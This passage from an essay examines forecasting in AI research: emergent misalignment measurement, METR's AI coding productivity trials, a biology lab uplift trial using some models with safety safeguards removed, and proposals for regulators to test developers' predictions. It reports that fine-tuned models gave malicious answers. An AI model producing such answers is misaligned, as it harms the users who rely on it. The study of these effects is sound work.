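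This is a good answer to someone who doubts that the effect exists, but it is less helpful for comparing models, as many researchers soon did. Quanta Magazine reports that models trained on bad medical or financial advice gave malicious answers 40% of the time, "compared to the original 5.9%". But the *Peer Review File* explains that the 40% came from the eight selected questions, for which the original figure was 20%. Part of the apparent sevenfold increase is therefore due to the change of questions, and the models were also different.

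Betley drew a similar distinction in a comment on *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a report by students at Georgia Tech. He wrote that it hardly matters whether you report 15% or 5% if you only want to know whether the effect exists, but that to claim one model shows more of it than another, you have to be sure you have counted only genuine cases.

The students had reused the 48 preregistered questions on small models trained on ordinary datasets, and found that the usual scoring counted too many answers as misaligned. One model, trained on stories, answered a question about scuba diving with rambling near-fiction, which the AI judge marked as misaligned. Another gave dangerous advice about an electrical outlet because it knew too little about electricity. When the students told the judge about each training dataset and asked it to ignore such cases, the measured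 rates of misalignment fell. Preregistering a question doesn't settle what counts as a bad answer to it, so the resolution rule was still incomplete.

The 48 questions have also lost some of their value as a safeguard. When Betley and colleagues fixed them, nobody knew which questions would produce a high rate. A researcher who uses them now can look up how other models answered and try several training datasets before reporting the one that scores highest. She would have to register her own dataset and scoring rule to get the original team's protection.

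Most researchers have kept the original method anyway. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, complain that the resulting rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the cut-off scores. They replace the single rate with separate measures of eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, using 3,202 test items. They exclude items on the subject a model was trained on, and compare most fine-tuned models with a second model trained on the same prompts but with good answers. Some models with nearly the same overall rate misbehave in very different ways. A researcher who predicts only that a dataset will "cause emergent misalignment" could therefore be right about the rate but wrong about how the model misbehaves.

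### Programmers who felt faster

Forecasts of how AI affects people's work have gone wrong in a different way, because the people doing the work could not tell how AI had affected it. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a trial of AI coding tools with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

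All the forecasters expected AI to speed the developers up, but it slowed them down. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it, economists expected 61, and machine-learning experts expected 62. Such a task actually took 119 minutes. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes.

According to METR (2026), the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Zero effect is just outside that range, about 2.2 standard errors from the estimate, while the developers' forecast is about 5.7 standard errors away. The evidence that the forecast was wrong is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the tools slowed people down.

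After working sometimes with AI and sometimes without, the developers lowered their estimate of the time AI saved only from 24% to 20%. This wasn't hindsight bias, since nobody had told them the outcome. If METR had checked the forecast by asking them how much time they had saved, it would have looked nearly perfect. A researcher who predicts that an AI agent will save her a day should therefore decide beforehand how she will measure the time, because her impression at the end may be little more than a repeat of her prediction.

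The result applies to AI tools from the first half of 2025. METR tried to update it with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). The 24% reduction in task time that developers had wrongly forecast for early 2025 is well within the returning group's interval, so a forecast about AI tools needs to specify the period it covers.

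METR warned in February 2026 that these estimates are unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Some developers finished fewer of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while they waited, so METR couldn't measure exactly how long each task took.

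Withholding the tasks that AI speeds up most lowers the estimate. Suppose AI shortens half of a developer's tasks by 10% and the other half by 60%, for an average saving of 35%. If she withholds half of the tasks in the second group, the measured average falls to 27%. For this reason, METR thinks that the true speed-up was probably larger than its figures, and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it has only weak evidence of how much faster.

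Developers in this trial withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so METR couldn't check the forecasts most worth checking. It could learn more about the withheld tasks by asking developers to forecast the time saved on every task they consider, including those they decline to submit. METR's plans include shorter experiments with better pay, and fixed tasks that developers don't choose. It also considered assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI, but this would probably drive away even more of the keenest AI users.

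Anyone who forecasts a study like this has to specify whether they are predicting the actual effect or the published estimate. Someone who expected AI to save developers 40% of their time in late 2025 could have been right about the actual saving but wrong about METR's estimate of it.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

A laboratory trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, had a clearer outcome. It tested whether language models help novices with the kind of work needed to reconstruct a virus. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks with proper materials but few instructions. The three most important tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Active Site randomly assigned some participants to use only the internet and the rest to use the internet and several language models, some of which had their biological safeguards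 removed.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report what 77 people had predicted. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The table gives the median forecast of the percentage of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

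| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages in the last row match five successes among 76 people in the internet-only group and four among 77 in the other group. With such small numbers, the forecast for the internet-only group wasn't clearly wrong. If the true rate were 12%, five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time. The forecasts for the other group were off by more than chance can plausibly explain. Even if the true rate were the 16% that superforecasters predicted, four or fewer of 77 people would succeed only about 0.3% of the time.

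The trial is less informative about how much the models helped. By a rough calculation, their true effect on the success rate could be anything from a fall of nine percentage points to a rise of six. That rules out the 15-point gain implied by the overall medians and, narrowly, the eight-point gain implied by the superforecasters' predictions. But access to a language model could still have nearly doubled a small chance of success.

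Virologists made the worst predictions, although they knew the most about the work. Their medians imply a gain of ten percentage points from language models, not much more than the superforecasters expected. Their main error was predicting that 30% of novices could do the tasks with the internet alone. Perhaps people who have done such work for years forget how many small things a beginner can get wrong. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small, though the ranking of the three groups held in more than 75% of the samples they redrew from the data. The virologists' poor showing isn't very surprising, since experts on the Social Science Prediction Platform also had no advantage in their own fields.

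### What forecasters said would change their minds

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%.

It's almost impossible to score a forecast like this by waiting. If no such outbreak happens, a forecaster who said 0.3% will have a surprisal of 0.004 bits and one who said 0.7% will have 0.010 bits, a difference too small to favour either. The trial let the forecasters make predictions that could be checked much sooner. To connect the trial to the risk, they also said in the survey how various trial results would change their risk estimates, much as the researcher with the truth probe wrote down her updates before her run.

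These questions were about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7% if 25% of novices with language models succeeded and only 5% of those without them did. It was 1.3% if 50% of novices with models succeeded, and 0.3% if only 5% did. The forecasters therefore thought the trial was relevant to the risk, but that a fivefold advantage in the laboratory would only about double it. That is reasonable, because an outbreak also requires that someone who can do the tasks wants to cause harm or has a serious accident.

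Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimates of the risk, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 forecasters who had predicted the result most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Their stated updates imply a change of about this size. Someone might have thought results of 25% and 5% equally likely, and expected to put the risk at 0.7% after the first and 0.3% after the second. Her estimate before the trial should then have been 0.5%, and a result of 5% should have lowered it by two-fifths. The median estimate actually fell by a third. Tetlock's hedgehogs missed the change implied by their own stated updates by a much wider margin, again by updating too little.

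The forecasters' starting estimates of the risk were lower than their other answers suggest. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with language models to succeed, and the stated risk for a result close to that was 0.7%. Yet the median starting estimate was 0.3%, the same as the stated risk for a result of 5%. Perhaps many forecasters connected the trial with the outbreak only when asked about it. The questions may also have exaggerated the connection, because someone who sees a series of increasingly alarming results may feel obliged to give higher risks each time.

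The comparison is loose, so other explanations are possible. The figures are group medians, which needn't be consistent with each other as one person's credences should be, and the imagined trial used newer models than the real one. The forecasters also saw one another's predictions before answering again. Their estimates moved much closer together, and some of them may have been following the group rather than the evidence. Testing whether people update as they said they would requires comparing each forecaster's stated update for a result near 5% with their later estimate, and showing the other forecasts to only half of the forecasters.

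The forecasters changed their minds more about questions closer to what the trial tested. Their estimates of how many novices could carry out the whole process of making a virus fell by much more than their estimates of the outbreak risk. After seeing the results, they also predicted that a repeat in 2026 would find a success rate of 7% with language models, rising to 11% by 2030. Half of the individual forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%. That range shows how closely the forecasters agreed, and the result of a repeat could easily fall outside it. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, a repeat with 77 people in the group would fall within it only 18% of the time, when exactly five succeeded. Parry and colleagues note that language models have been exceeding most forecasters' near-term expectations on benchmarks, so a repeat could find a higher success rate than the forecasters predicted.

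### Testing developers on their own models

The companies that build AI models are especially well placed to make predictions about them, because they choose when a model's training ends and who tests it. OpenAI made an early attempt with GPT-4. The GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) says that shortly after training began, the company predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The company fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Before training ended, it also registered predictions of how well GPT-4 would solve programming problems of various difficulties. The loss prediction was very accurate, and most of the programming predictions were close, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems.

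OpenAI published these predictions together with the results, so outsiders had to trust its account of when it made them. The method works best for quantities that change smoothly as models grow. For example, GPT-4's loss curve would not have shown what happens when someone fine-tunes such a model on insecure code.

Companies and regulators run evaluations to test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, but users will put the model in situations that no evaluation covered. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes addressing this gap with a "prediction evaluation", in which a developer sees the results of some evaluations and has to predict the results of others. A developer that can't do this probably can't predict what the model will do after its public release either.

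Chan's main example is an imagined system in which developers need a licence to release risky models. The regulator writes new tests that cover the same category of task as the developer's tests but with more varied inputs. It describes them in detail to the developer, who works in a monitored setting and can't run them. Before anyone runs the tests, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each one. If the developer's predictions are little better than chance, the regulator could demand more evaluations, require closer monitoring after release or block the release.

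"Little better than chance" needs a careful definition, because if the model succeeds at 90% of the tests, a developer who understands nothing about it can score 90% by always answering yes. Chan suggests the better standard of comparing the developer with people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and how much computing power went into training it. The regulator would also need a fairly long list of tests. With 20 yes-or-no questions on which each answer is equally likely, someone who guesses will get 14 or more right about 6% of the time. Asking for credences instead of yes-or-no answers would let the regulator distinguish a developer who was sure and wrong from one who had admitted to not knowing.

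Chan also considers punishing some mistakes more than others, since it's more dangerous to underestimate what a model can do than to overestimate it. He sees that this would encourage developers to exaggerate, and the Brier score shows by how much. Suppose a developer believes that its model has probability p of succeeding at a dangerous task, and the regulator multiplies the penalty by four whenever the model succeeds. If the developer reports x, it expects a penalty of:

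4p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

A developer that believes the probability is p minimises its expected penalty by reporting x = 4p/(1 + 3p), so one that believes 20% should report 50% to minimise the penalty. Even with equal penalties, a developer that wants a licence has a strong reason to report whatever number will get it. Chan suggests judging the developer's reasoning as well as its answers, and looking for developers that repeatedly overestimate.

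He isn't sure that predicting evaluation results in advance is worth the trouble. A developer who doubts its evaluations could run more of them without predicting anything, and if the model passes those too, the developer might be justified in releasing it even though some results were surprising. This is a serious objection, but no number of tests will cover everything that users try. Suppose two developers' models pass the same 200 tests, and one developer predicted nearly all the detailed results while the other was often wrong about why its model passed. The first developer has more reason to trust its expectations about situations the tests didn't cover. Once a company has decided to run the extra tests, writing down predictions first adds very little work.

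Chan also worries that accuracy may hardly differ between developers or between models. If nobody can predict evaluation results well, a single study could establish that, and examining each company separately would be pointless. Karvonen and colleagues' test of interpretability tools resembles such a study, with AI predictors in place of developers.

Chan recommends that developers first run internal trials of how well they predict, varying the time, information and computing power the predictors get. Developers have little reason to cheat when no licence depends on the score. A company's evaluation writers could start with their next model by sending a colleague their probabilities for the results before they run the tests.
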